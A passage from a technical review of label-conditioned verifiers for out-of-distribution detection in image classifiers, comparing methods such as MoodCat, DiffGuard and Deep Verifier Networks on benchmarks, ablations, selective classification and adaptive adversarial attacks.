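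They also found that the choice of OOD dataset affected scores more than the choice of detector. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ten detectors averaged over 90% on iNaturalist and under 60% on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs of the known classes. To find out how much information the detectors were missing, Long and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's features to separate in-distribution images from half of each OOD dataset, which no ordinary detector could do in advance:

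| OOD dataset | Best of ten detectors | Linear classifier trained on OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Textures | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 93.8% | 97.1% |
| NINCO | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| SSB-hard | 77.2% | 96.8% |

iNaturalist and Textures leave little room to tell good detectors apart. On SSB-hard, by contrast, the features contain a great deal that the detectors do not use, so a verifier could still make a clear difference there. DiffGuard's ImageNet tests included iNaturalist and OpenImage-O but neither NINCO nor SSB-hard.

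### Running costs

Confidence-based scores such as the energy score add almost no computation, because the classifier has already computed the logits. ODIN requires a gradient and a second pass through the classifier, and the nearest-neighbour method requires searching a stored bank of training features.

DiffGuard is very slow. On one V100 graphics card, Gao and colleagues measured 0.05 images per second with classifier guidance and 0.53 with classifier-free guidance, or about 20 seconds and 2 seconds per image. Checking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on that card would take more than 11 days with classifier guidance and about 26 hours with classifier-free guidance. The classifier-guided version is also more accurate. Newer hardware would shorten these times, as would running DiffGuard only when a faster detector is unsure. If one image in ten needed DiffGuard, the slower version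 would average about 2 seconds per image.

MoodCat's encoder, decoder and binary classifier have 4.6 million parameters in total and need 0.41 billion multiply-and-add operations per image. Yang and colleagues compare this with 23.3 million parameters and 1.3 billion operations for a ResNet50, so using MoodCat to check a ResNet50's predictions adds about a third to the computation.

The two image-similarity measures add to that overhead but improve detection little. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the binary classifier alone reached an AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 89.6% for all three scorers together. LPIPS alone reached 73.9% and DISTS 72.1%, so neither would have beaten even the lower published score for energy on this pair. Most of MoodCat's performance therefore comes from the classifier, a trained network that receives the image and the label as well as the regenerated picture.

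Che and colleagues' verifier averages 100 decoder outputs to score each image, although they describe it as needing a single forward pass at test time, like maximum softmax probability. The decoder has only four layers and can process the 100 codes as one batch, so the delay may be short, but the computation is still 100 times that of one reconstruction.

The paper also lists lost accuracy as a drawback of ODIN and the Mahalanobis method. It reports that their changes to the input raise the classifier's error from 4.51% to 4.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.27% to 22.37% on CIFAR-100. A system could avoid this by computing the detection score from the altered image and predicting the label from the original.

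### Standings in 2026

The current version of OpenOOD, a standardized benchmark for out-of-distribution detection, is v1.5, which has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. "Full-spectrum" versions of the two ImageNet tests add in-distribution images with a changed style or quality, which a detector should accept. A verifier that works as intended should do well on these tests, since the labels still fit the images.

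Recent comparisons on these datasets leave verifiers out. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) draws on the leaderboard and on published papers for results from 22 earlier methods, and none of them is a verifier. Wang and Xiao ran 18 detectors under the v1.5 rules, again without one. These are some of their near-OOD AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
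|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 75.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 80.2% | 81.6% | not run |
| LogitGap (uses the outputs) | 88.7% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 76.7% |
| CADRef (uses class-specific information) | 89.0% | 79.6% | 85.6% | 79.6% |
| Scale (rescales the features) | 82.6% | 81.0% | 84.8% | 81.4% |

Of the 18 detectors, nearest neighbours is the best on CIFAR-10, LogitGap on CIFAR-100, CADRef on ImageNet-200 and Scale on ImageNet-1K, though Scale is among the worst on CIFAR-10.

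DiffGuard's 90.9% on CIFAR-10 would still rank narrowly first in that column if results from the two versions of OpenOOD are comparable. Nearest neighbours scored almost the same in both, 90.55% and 90.64%, which suggests that they are. MoodCat's lead on CIFAR-100 would be larger. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and no outside images in training, it scored 85.9%, while Wang and Xiao found 78.5% for maximum softmax probability and 79.3% for Scale. The classifiers and the benchmark differ, so confirming this seven-point lead would require a test under the same rules.

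False positive rates are even harder to compare across papers. Wang and Xiao point out that OpenOOD's evaluation code treats OOD inputs as the positive class. Its "FPR at 95% TPR" is therefore the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. MoodCat's figures use the opposite convention, defined earlier. For example, a detector might score five in-distribution inputs at 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75, and five OOD inputs at 0.93, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. A threshold that accepts every in-distribution input also accepts one OOD input, which is a false positive rate of 20% under MoodCat's convention. A threshold that catches every OOD input also rejects two in-distribution inputs, which is a rate of 40% under OpenOOD's. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

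Image-text models have beaten earlier results on some of these tests. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports an AUROC of 91.8% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, about two points above both verifiers, and 84.2% on ImageNet against NINCO. Its method uses CLIP, which was trained on far broader data than DiffGuard or MoodCat.

The hardest recent test is Fi-ImageNet-1k, a set of 655 images wrongly included in ImageNet's validation set. An earlier project had relabelled the whole validation set and left 2,597 images without any of the thousand labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues had people examine each of these, using image searches and AI-written descriptions, and kept those they could assign to a definite class outside the list. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet labels "electric ray". Because the images were collected together with the in-distribution images, a detector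 cannot rely on differences in source or resizing.

At a 95% true positive rate, the best detector on EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of these images, compared with 16.9% of those in NINCO. The lowest acceptance rate for these images across eight classifiers and 21 detectors was 64.4%. Because there are only 655 of them, the rates are uncertain by up to about 4 points either way, far less than the gap between the two datasets.

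Image-text models detected unknown objects better when they had suitable negative labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a large language model for 20 close relatives of every ImageNet class and used the names in the NegLabel score. The false positive rate averaged 58.6% over eight image-text models, compared with 74.6% for negative labels from WordNet, and the best model reached 51.3%. When they supplied the true names of the unknown objects instead, the average fell to 13.8% and the best model reached 6.0%. The models could evidently distinguish unknown objects from similar ImageNet classes when given the right names.

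A verifier needs the predicted label but no list of unknown class names. Fi-ImageNet-1k would be a demanding test for a verifier because human checkers once accepted a label that did not fit for each of its images. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not include a verifier in their comparison.

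## Experiments that remove, replace or correct the label

A verifier can score well on a benchmark without using the label. It might reject an elephant labelled "horse" only because elephants are unfamiliar, in which case it would give the elephant the same score with any other label. Ablations, in which researchers remove or alter one part of a system and measure the change, can help show whether the verifier uses the label.

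### MoodCat without the label

Yang and colleagues, who designed MoodCat, replaced its generator with one that receives the masked image but no label. Detection became much worse:

| In-distribution and OOD data | AUROC with label | AUROC without | FPR with label | FPR without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.6% | 63.6% | 42.0% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 52.5% | 50.2% | 96.7% |

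For comparison, leaving out the mask in both training and testing lowered AUROC by only about one point. The second row may exaggerate the effect of the label, because its "with label" figures match those of the MoodCat version that also trained on unlabelled Tiny ImageNet pictures. MoodCat scored 85.9% without those pictures.

Removing the label also affects the scorers. MoodCat's binary classifier learns what a mismatch looks like from familiar images redrawn under a wrong label. A generator without labels can't produce such examples, so the main scorer loses its negative training data. The results for the separate scorers on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 suggest how much this could matter:

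| Scorers, all with the label-conditioned generator | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | 89.1% | 42.8% |
| LPIPS | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| DISTS | 72.1% | 82.0% |
| LPIPS and DISTS | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| All three | 89.6% | 42.0% |

If the label-free version had to rely on the two similarity measures, the fair comparison is between 74.8% and 63.6%. Removing the label would then account for about 11 points of the drop, and losing the binary classifier for the other 15.

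The binary classifier may outperform LPIPS and DISTS because it compares the original and redrawn images better, or because it directly judges whether the label matches the original image. Training one version without the redrawn image and another without the label would show which explanation is right, but the published ablations include neither.

The label-free MoodCat is also a poor example of what a detector can do without a verifier. It scores 63.6%, far below the 79.7% that Yang and colleagues measured for the energy detector on the same pair of datasets. The ablation shows that MoodCat depends on its label, but other detectors work well without one.

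### Weaker guidance in DiffGuard

One of Gao and colleagues' ablations of DiffGuard comes close to removing the label. In the version with classifier guidance, they removed the two techniques that make the guidance effective: computing the gradient on an estimated clean image and blanking out random patches. The label then made no visible difference to the regenerated images. Average AUROC on the four ImageNet test sets was 55.6%, compared with 76.6% for the full method. Either technique alone gave most of the improvement, with an AUROC of 71.8% for the patches and 75.2% for the clean image.

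DiffGuard relies on the label changing the picture. Part of the gain in detection could still come from the classifier's confidence, since a less confident prediction gives a larger gradient. An input the classifier is unsure about then changes more and looks more like a mismatch, even if its label is right.

The comparison with DiffNB on CIFAR-10 is more informative. DiffNB also compares logits but doesn't try to expose a mismatch with the label, and DiffGuard leads it by only 0.1 points. The two methods also add and remove noise differently, so this isn't a clean ablation, but the small lead gives little reason to think the label contributed much to DiffGuard's result there.

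### Deep Verifier Networks with parts removed

Che and colleagues write that they cannot remove the label, because estimating $p(x \mid y)$ is the core of their method. They altered other parts instead and tested each version on CIFAR-10 against house numbers:

| Version | AUROC | OOD images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| No penalty on class information in the code | 84.7% | 62.6% |
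| Standard normal prior in place of the corrected one | 96.7% | 95.3% |
| Encoder also receives the label | 95.5% | 93.7% |

The penalty makes the largest difference. One would expect the drop to 84.7% if the decoder had started to ignore the label, but the penalty may also simply make house numbers harder to reconstruct.

Che and colleagues' other results suggest that a verifier can do well on this pair without the penalty. The versions built on Glow and PixelCNN don't have it and scored 98.5% and 98.6%. The penalty may therefore correct a weakness of this autoencoder that other density models don't share.

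The corrected prior contributes 2.5 points. It depends only on the code, so this part of the score measures how familiar the image is and does not check the label.

The last row tests the decision to hide the label from the encoder. Che and colleagues hid it because a wrong label at test time might disrupt the encoding. But every CIFAR-10 label is wrong for a house number, so any disruption should produce unusual codes and make house numbers easier to detect. The harm would have to come from misclassified CIFAR-10 images. If these make up 4.5% of the total, as they do for the DenseNet in the same paper, they can lower AUROC by at most 4.5 points, and only if all their scores fall from above those of every house number to below them. The actual drop is 3.7 points. Misclassified images should already have had low scores, so giving the encoder the label probably also changed what the networks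 learned.

A simpler experiment would keep the trained verifier fixed and change only the label it receives. If an image of a horse scores as well with the label "giraffe" as with "horse", the verifier is not using the label. Fetaya and colleagues ran this check on Glow, but Deep Verifier Networks does not include it in its ablations.

### Wrong labels on familiar images

Verifiers train on true labels but receive predicted ones at test time. Some of those predictions are wrong even for in-distribution images. For example, MoodCat's base classifier correctly labeled 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images but only 76.7% of CIFAR-100 images.

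Suppose a perfect consistency checker gives every fitting pair a high score and every mismatched pair the same low score. It can't separate a misclassified image from an OOD one, so those comparisons are ties, which count as half. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the checker's AUROC is

$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a) = \frac{1 + a}{2}$$

That is 97.5% for CIFAR-10 and 88.3% for CIFAR-100. The false positive rate on CIFAR-100 would look even worse. To reach the 95% pass rate, the checker has to accept 79% of the misclassified images, and since it can't tell OOD images from these, it would accept about 79% of the OOD images too.

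When MoodCat was trained on CIFAR-100 without outside images, it accepted 54% of CIFAR-10 images as in-distribution (its false positive rate). At the same threshold, it must have accepted at least 79% of misclassified CIFAR-100 images. MoodCat was therefore more likely to accept a familiar image with a wrong label than an unfamiliar image.

The contrast is greater for Deep Verifier Networks. The DenseNet misclassified 22.3% of CIFAR-100 images. If the verifier received predicted labels, as its procedure specifies, it must have accepted at least 78% of those misclassified images at the threshold where it accepts 95% of all CIFAR-100 images. Yet Che and colleagues report that it accepted only 1% of Tiny ImageNet images.

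Many CIFAR-100 errors confuse similar classes, such as one kind of tree with another, and a nearly correct label is hard to identify as wrong. This can explain some of the gap between 78% and 1%, but the size of the gap suggests that the verifier was responding mostly to how unfamiliar the images were. That fits the mathematical argument that a conditional density is dominated by the density of the image. It also makes a good result on the usual benchmark weak evidence for Che and colleagues' claim that one score can detect both OOD inputs and misclassifications.

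### DiffGuard with labels from an oracle

Gao and colleagues tried to find out how much the base classifier's mistakes hold DiffGuard back. They replaced the classifier's predictions with those of an imaginary "oracle", which gives in-distribution images their true labels and OOD images random ones:

| Test | AUROC, classifier's labels | AUROC, oracle's labels | FPR, classifier's labels | FPR, oracle's labels |
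|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 98.4% | 49.1% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet, classifier guidance | 76.6% | 89.7% | 79.4% | 48.7% |
| ImageNet, classifier-free guidance | 71.0% | 96.6% | 84.1% | 18.7% |

The DiffGuard paper concludes that the method can improve as classifiers become more accurate. However, its oracle gives in-distribution images their true labels and OOD images random ones, and only the first change corresponds to a more accurate classifier. Even a perfect classifier would have to give an OOD image one of the known labels, and it would not choose at random. For a picture of a donkey, a CIFAR-10 classifier is likely to choose "horse" or "deer". A random choice is just as likely to be "ship" or "truck", which is much easier to recognize as a mismatch.

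A full experiment would have four conditions, of which Gao and colleagues report two. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

| | OOD images get predicted labels | OOD images get random labels |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution images get predicted labels | 90.9% | not reported |
| In-distribution images get true labels | not reported | 98.4% |

The lower left cell would show the benefit of a perfect classifier, and we can put an upper limit on that benefit. AUROC is the fraction of OOD images that an in-distribution image outscores, averaged over all in-distribution images. If the classifier gets 5% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, correcting their labels changes 5% of the terms in that average, so AUROC can rise by at most 5 points, to 95.9%. The oracle raised it by 7.5 points, so at least 2.5 points must come from the random labels.

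The random labels probably account for a larger share, because the limit of 5 points assumes that every misclassified image first scored below all the OOD images and then above all of them. If the misclassified images had already scored above half of the OOD images, correcting their labels could add at most 2.5 points, and the random labels would account for the other 5. The same reasoning gives no useful limit on ImageNet, where a ResNet50 misclassifies roughly a quarter of the images.

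Random labels also make the CIFAR-10 test easier in a way that has little to do with checking the image. In that test, DiffGuard compares the base classifier's logits for the input with its logits for the regenerated picture. Suppose the classifier labels a donkey "horse" and the oracle supplies "truck". If the regenerated picture looks like a truck, the two sets of logits will differ because the highest logit is for "horse" in one and "truck" in the other.

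Checking whether the oracle's label matches the classifier's own prediction would achieve much of the same effect without generating an image. The two would agree on 95% of in-distribution images but, by chance, on only 10% of OOD images. Accepting every match would give an AUROC of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 10%. DiffGuard did better with the oracle, but part of its 98.4% AUROC comes from information that no real system would have.

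On ImageNet, DiffGuard compares the images with DISTS, which avoids this problem. Classifier-free guidance gained far more from the oracle than classifier guidance did. Gao and colleagues point out that classifier guidance still uses the ResNet50's gradient, which can push the image in a wrong direction even when the label is correct. The results with classifier-free guidance are good evidence that DiffGuard can detect a clearly wrong label. Its score of 71.0% on the ordinary test shows how much harder it is to detect that the best available label is wrong.

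### When rejecting an error counts as a mistake

The oracle also removes an oddity of the usual OOD test, which penalizes a verifier for rejecting misclassified images. Suppose that a system receives 1,000 in-distribution inputs and 100 OOD inputs, and that its classifier gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong. A "familiarity detector" measures only how usual an input looks, so errors pass at about the same rate as correct predictions. A verifier catches most of the errors but is slightly worse at detecting OOD inputs. Take these made-up results:

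| | Familiarity detector | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted, of 950 | 903 | 910 |
| Wrong predictions accepted, of 50 | 47 | 10 |
| OOD inputs accepted, of 100 | 20 | 30 |
| In-distribution inputs accepted | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| Accepted predictions that are wrong or OOD | 6.9% | 4.2% |

The verifier is a worse OOD detector because it accepts fewer in-distribution inputs and more OOD ones. But a user of the system would get 7 more correct answers and 27 fewer bad ones.

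Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe two ways of scoring. In OOD detection, the score should separate OOD inputs from all in-distribution inputs, including misclassified ones. In selective classification, where a classifier may decline to answer, it should separate correct predictions from both misclassified and OOD inputs.

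They measure the second task by the average cost of an accepted prediction. An accepted misclassification costs $\beta$, an accepted OOD input costs $1-\beta$, and a correct prediction costs nothing. If a system accepts $A$ predictions in all, of which $E$ are misclassifications and $O$ are OOD inputs, the selective risk is

$$R = \frac{\beta E + (1-\beta)\,O}{A}$$

If accepting an OOD input and accepting a misclassification are weighted equally ($\beta = 0.5$), the risk in the example is 3.5% for the familiarity detector and 2.1% for the verifier. If accepting an OOD input is weighted four times as heavily ($\beta = 0.2$), the familiarity detector has a slightly lower risk, 2.6% against 2.7%. The ranking also depends on how common OOD inputs are, which the operator usually doesn't know.

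Established detectors show the same conflict. Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how well several scores separate correct predictions from each kind of failure. The OOD column averages nine datasets:

| Score | AUROC, correct against misclassified | AUROC, correct against OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% |
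| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% |

The energy score does about one point better than softmax on OOD inputs but eight points worse on misclassified ones. On iNaturalist, it beat softmax on the usual OOD test but was no better at separating OOD images from correct predictions (94.1% against 94.2%). Its advantage on the usual test came from scoring misclassified images more like correct ones, which improves the result on that test.

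This affects how to interpret comparisons between verifiers and older detectors. Energy and ViM, two of the main detectors that MoodCat and DiffGuard are compared with, benefit from a test that treats the classifier's errors as inputs to accept. A verifier that rejected those errors would look better under selective classification, but the high pass rates on CIFAR-100 mean we can't assume that verifiers reject them.

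### Using confidence and consistency together

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real selective classifiers, which can decline to answer, with an ideal one that accepts all correct predictions before any wrong ones. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$ and the system accepts a share $c$ of inputs, the ideal accuracy on accepted inputs is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ otherwise. With ideal selection, a classifier with 95% accuracy could answer 95% of in-distribution inputs without error. If it had to answer 98%, its accuracy on those inputs would be at most 96.9%.

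Real systems fall short partly because they rank inputs in the wrong order. Rabanser and Papernot find that rescaling a classifier's confidences to match its accuracy hardly helps, since it rarely changes the order. Scores that use richer features or combine several models do better. A verifier could also help, because it can rank a high-confidence mistake below a low-confidence correct answer.

An OOD score can be used alongside a confidence score. Li and colleagues accept a prediction only if each score passes its own threshold.

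They rate such a system by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted predictions that are correct) and recall (here, the share of all in-distribution inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly). In the made-up example, F1 is 91.7% for the familiarity detector and 93.3% for the verifier. Li and colleagues report the best F1 over all pairs of thresholds, which can never be lower than the best F1 from either score alone, since one threshold can be set to accept everything. This figure is optimistic, because the thresholds of a deployed system have to be chosen without the test data.

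SIRC, the method that Xia and Bouganis propose, merges the two scores without a second threshold. Let $S_1$ be a confidence score with maximum $S_1^{\max}$, and let $S_2$ be a score based on features that is lower for OOD inputs. The combined score is

$$C = -\big(S_1^{\max} - S_1\big)\big(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\big)$$

Here $a$ is three standard deviations below the average $S_2$ on in-distribution data, and $b$ is one divided by the standard deviation. For an input with average $S_2$, the second bracket is 1.05, so the score depends almost entirely on confidence. For an input with $S_2$ six standard deviations below average, the bracket is about 21, and a softmax probability of 99% gives about the same score as 80% would on an average input. But if the softmax probability rounds to exactly 1, $C$ is 0, the highest possible score, however unusual the features are.

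SIRC raised the AUROC for separating correct predictions from OOD inputs to 93.4% when it used softmax entropy as the confidence score and a ViM-style residual as the second score, $S_2$. It lost less than 0.2 points on misclassified inputs compared with entropy alone. A verifier's consistency score could replace $S_2$, especially if it measures familiarity more than agreement with the label.

A second score may help little on near-OOD inputs, where verifiers are most needed. Li and colleagues found that adding an OOD score to softmax confidence helped considerably on far-OOD inputs but only marginally on near-OOD ones. In their tests, both scores came from the same classifier. A separately trained verifier might help more if it can reject a label as plausible as "horse" for a donkey.

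## Tests against inputs built to deceive

Adversarial examples should be easier for a verifier to reject than a picture of a donkey labelled "horse". If an attacker alters a picture of a horse so that the classifier answers "giraffe", the picture still looks like a horse, so the label should fit it badly. Che and colleagues therefore expect a verifier to do well on adversarial examples.

### Why a false label should stand out

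Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Trust but Verify*, put the argument in geometric terms. Let $\mathcal{X}_j$ be the set of all valid inputs with label $j$, and suppose that valid inputs with different labels always lie at least $2r_0$ apart. A verifier could measure the distance from an input to the nearest valid example of its predicted label:

$$d_j(x) = \min_{c \in \mathcal{X}_j} \|x - c\|$$

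If an attacker moves a valid picture of a horse by a distance $\delta$ smaller than $r_0$, the altered picture is at most $\delta$ from a valid horse. By the triangle inequality, it is at least $2r_0 - \delta$ from every valid giraffe. With $r_0 = 5$ and $\delta = 2$, those distances are at most 2 and at least 8, respectively. A verifier that rejects distances above 5 would therefore reject the label "giraffe" for any change of this size.

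The same paper explains why the classifier has no such protection. The classifier uses a compressed version of the input, in which two distant pictures can end up close together, so a small change to the picture can move its compressed version across a class boundary. A verifier that compares pictures at full size avoids the compression. But finding the nearest valid picture of a giraffe requires a model of everything a giraffe can look like, and Yi and colleagues' guarantee assumes that this model works well. In practice the model is another neural network, which an attacker can also target.

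What the attacker knows therefore matters a great deal. Some tests use attacks aimed only at the classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the verifier and looks for a change to the input that fools both.

### Redrawing the image from one capsule

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, built an early check of this kind into capsule networks. These networks replace single neurons with small groups, called capsules, that output a vector or matrix. The top layer has one capsule per class. Its output indicates whether the class is present and describes properties of the particular example, such as the slant of a handwritten digit. A second network is trained to redraw the image from the output of the true class's capsule, with all the others set to zero. At test time, it uses the predicted class's capsule instead.

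Write $v_{\hat{y}}(x)$ for that capsule's output and $r$ for the redrawing network. The system rejects an input if

$$\big\|x - r(v_{\hat{y}}(x))\big\|_2 > \theta$$

where 95% of ordinary validation images fall below $\theta$. The redrawing network trains alongside the classifier and depends on its features, so it is not a fully separate verifier, but it performs the same check.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, extended the idea to ordinary convolutional networks. One version divides the last hidden layer into a group of neurons for each class and reconstructs the image from the predicted class's group. Another reconstructs it from the whole layer, ignoring the label. They report the undetected rate, the share of all attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the check.

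The check worked very well on handwritten digits against attacks aimed at the classifier alone. Most attack methods had an undetected rate of 0% for all three networks. The exception was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes. When it aimed for a particular false label, its undetected rate was 2% for the capsule network, 8% for the convolutional network that used the label and 47% for the one that did not. But on house numbers, the same attack got past all three at least 90% of the time. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the pixel-by-pixel distance, which is a poorer measure of visual similarity for colour photographs.

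The check also caught errors that no attacker had caused. Qin and colleagues applied 17 kinds of corruption to the digits, including fog, blur and inverted colours. Fog made the capsule network misclassify 84% of the images, and the check caught all of those errors. Under every corruption, at most 4.1% of the images were misclassified and still passed the check. These figures don't show how many correctly classified images the check rejected. Those rejections matter too, because corrupted digits still have valid labels.

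### When the attack also targets the redrawing

Both papers then tried an adaptive attack that seeks a false label and a small reconstruction error together. These are the undetected rates for one attack method, with and without the second aim, when the attacker wants a particular false label:

| Network | Digits, classifier only | Digits, adaptive | House numbers, classifier only | House numbers, adaptive |
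|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 0% | 34% | 46% | 79% |
| Convolutional, uses the label | 0% | 68% | 90% | 98% |
| Convolutional, ignores the label | 0% | 71% | 86% | 99% |

On digits, the second aim reduced the share of attacks that fooled the capsule network from 86% to 51%. But a check that had stopped every such attack now missed a third of all attempts.

The results for convolutional networks give little support to Qin and colleagues' conclusion that using the label helps against adaptive attacks. In the table, using the label lowers the undetected rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points. When the attack could aim for any false label, the digit network that used the label had a higher undetected rate than the one that didn't, at 88% compared with 71%.

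The images that succeeded as attacks were often no longer deceptive, because they had come to look like the target class. Many of the house numbers that Frosst and colleagues pushed towards "0" looked like a 0, and on pictures of clothing the attack never made the capsule network classify a shoe as trousers. If an altered 6 looks like a 0, the label "0" fits, and a verifier is right to accept it. This defence is fair, but it rests on sample pictures rather than on ratings by people. The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range on digits and 10% on house numbers, which is enough to redraw a simple shape. Qin and colleagues add that attacks on convolutional networks rarely produced images that resembled the target class.

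An attacker can also place a visible patch in the scene. Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, applied the same check to patches covering 40% of the image and concluded that adaptive attacks do not neutralize it. On CIFAR-10, the best adaptive patches fooled their three networks on 36% to 57% of images. The check caught only a fifth or slightly less of these successful attacks, while rejecting 5% of ordinary images. It therefore helps somewhat, but the result is weak for an attack that a person would notice in the image.

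### High scores against attacks on the classifier alone

Deep Verifier Networks, which estimate the density of an image given its label, have some of the best published results on adversarial examples. Che and colleagues tested them with three attack methods against two classifiers on each of three datasets. The verifier's AUROC ranged from 95% to 100%, compared with 72% to 99.5% for Mahalanobis distance. The competing detectors were tuned on adversarial examples from a fourth attack method, while the verifier needed none.

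All these attacks targeted only the classifier and did not try to raise the verifier's score, so the results do not show how well the verifier would work against an attacker who knows about it. The encoder and decoder are ordinary neural networks, so an attacker with access to them could search for a change to the input that raises the score, just as they would search for one that fools the classifier.

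It is also unclear whether the verifier detected false labels or unusual noise. In all six combinations of classifier and dataset, it did worst against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and best against the basic iterative method, which generally makes larger changes. A check of the label should not do worse on smaller changes, since an image that has changed less fits its false label no better. *MixDefense* (2021) uses a verifier that redraws the image to detect small changes, on the grounds that the image contradicts its label most clearly when the change is small. The opposite pattern in Deep Verifier Networks suggests that part of the score measures how unfamiliar the noise looks.

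### Attacking the weakest part

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers*, tested their verifier, ContraNet, much more severely. ContraNet is a close relative of MoodCat. It compresses the image into a code and redraws it under the predicted label, but does not mask anything first. Three scorers then look for a mismatch, and any one of them can reject the input:

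- a trained network that compares features of the original and the redrawn image
- SSIM, the measure of structural similarity
- a network that judges whether the redrawn image looks realistic, since a conflict between picture and label tends to spoil the result

The designers included adversarial examples in the training data of the first scorer. They report robust accuracy, which is the share of attacks that fail, either because the classifier resists or because the verifier rejects the input. These are results on CIFAR-10 when each colour value could change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, and ContraNet rejected 5% of ordinary images:

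| Target of the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier only | 91% |
| Classifier and every part of ContraNet | 64% |
| Classifier and the feature comparison only | 38% |
| The same, with an adversarially trained classifier | 90% |

Attacking fewer parts worked better because the search was simpler and the feature comparison contributes most to detection when changes are small. If Yang and colleagues had stopped after the second test, ContraNet would have seemed far more robust than it is. Any robustness figure from an adaptive attack may be too high in the same way, since a better attack may still exist. ContraNet still did much better than four earlier detectors, whose robust accuracies were all below 1% under the same limit.

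Like Frosst and colleagues, the designers observe that images from successful attacks begin to resemble the false label. But their examples allow changes of up to half the brightness range. With a limit of 8 brightness steps, about 3% of the full range, 62% of attacks still succeeded. A change that small is hardly enough to make a horse look like a cat, so most of those images were presumably still deceptive.

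The last row of the table replaces the normal base classifier with an adversarially trained one, meaning one trained on attacked images with their true labels. Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. This one labels 85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.5% for the normal classifier. Adding a verifier alone doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, so this combination loses one of the verifier's advantages.

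### A verifier trained on its own failures

One way to keep that accuracy is to train only the verifier on attacks. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) does this with a verifier that is a second classifier and generates no images. The verifier has the same labels as the base classifier and starts as an exact copy of it. The base classifier then stays fixed while the verifier continues to train.

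For each training image $x$ with true label $y$, the method looks for a hard example $\tilde{x}$ within 8 brightness steps of $x$. The hard example should make the base classifier choose a particular false label, make the current verifier miss the true label, and produce internal activations typical of the false label. The search repeats as the verifier improves, so the examples keep exposing its current weaknesses.

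The third aim requires a record of each class's typical activations, called an activation signature. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 activations of the base classifier that best separate real members of the class from attacked images carrying its label. They record the median and spread of each activation. A hard example should be close to the signature of its false label and far from the others. The signatures are used only in training.

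The verifier then minimizes the average over training images of

$$L = \ell\big(g(x), y\big) + 1.5\,\ell\big(g(\tilde{x}), y\big) + 0.5\,\text{KL}\big(p_f(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_g(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the base classifier, $g$ is the verifier, $p_f$ and $p_g$ are their softmax probabilities, and $\ell$ is a slightly smoothed cross-entropy loss. The first two terms reward the true label on ordinary and attacked images. The third keeps the verifier's answers on ordinary images close to those of the base classifier.

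At test time, the base classifier predicts $\hat{y}$, and the score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the same label:

$$A(x) = 1 - p_g(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

The system rejects an input when $A(x)$ is too high, whereas a consistency score leads to rejection when it is too low. Each predicted label has its own threshold, set so that 95% of ordinary held-out images with that prediction pass. Suppose the base classifier labels an altered image of a horse "giraffe" and the verifier gives "giraffe" a probability of 30%. The score is 0.7, so the system rejects the image if the threshold for "giraffe" is 0.6. Separate thresholds help because the verifier may give some labels lower probabilities than others, even on ordinary images.

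The verifier is less accurate than the base classifier it checks, correctly labeling 86% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images compared with the classifier's 93%. The system still outputs the base classifier's label, so the main drawback for ordinary users is that it rejects 5% to 6% of ordinary images.

### Results under adaptive attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat attacked inputs as the positive class. Their false positive rate is therefore the share of ordinary images that the system rejects, while AUROC means the same as before. Each test uses 1,000 altered images that had already fooled the base classifier, and the attack on each detector also works against that detector's own score. On CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs:

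| Detector | AUROC | Successful attacks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1% | 57% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 3.0% | 98% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 2.7% | 99% |
| Energy | 1.9% | 99% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 0.6% | 100% |

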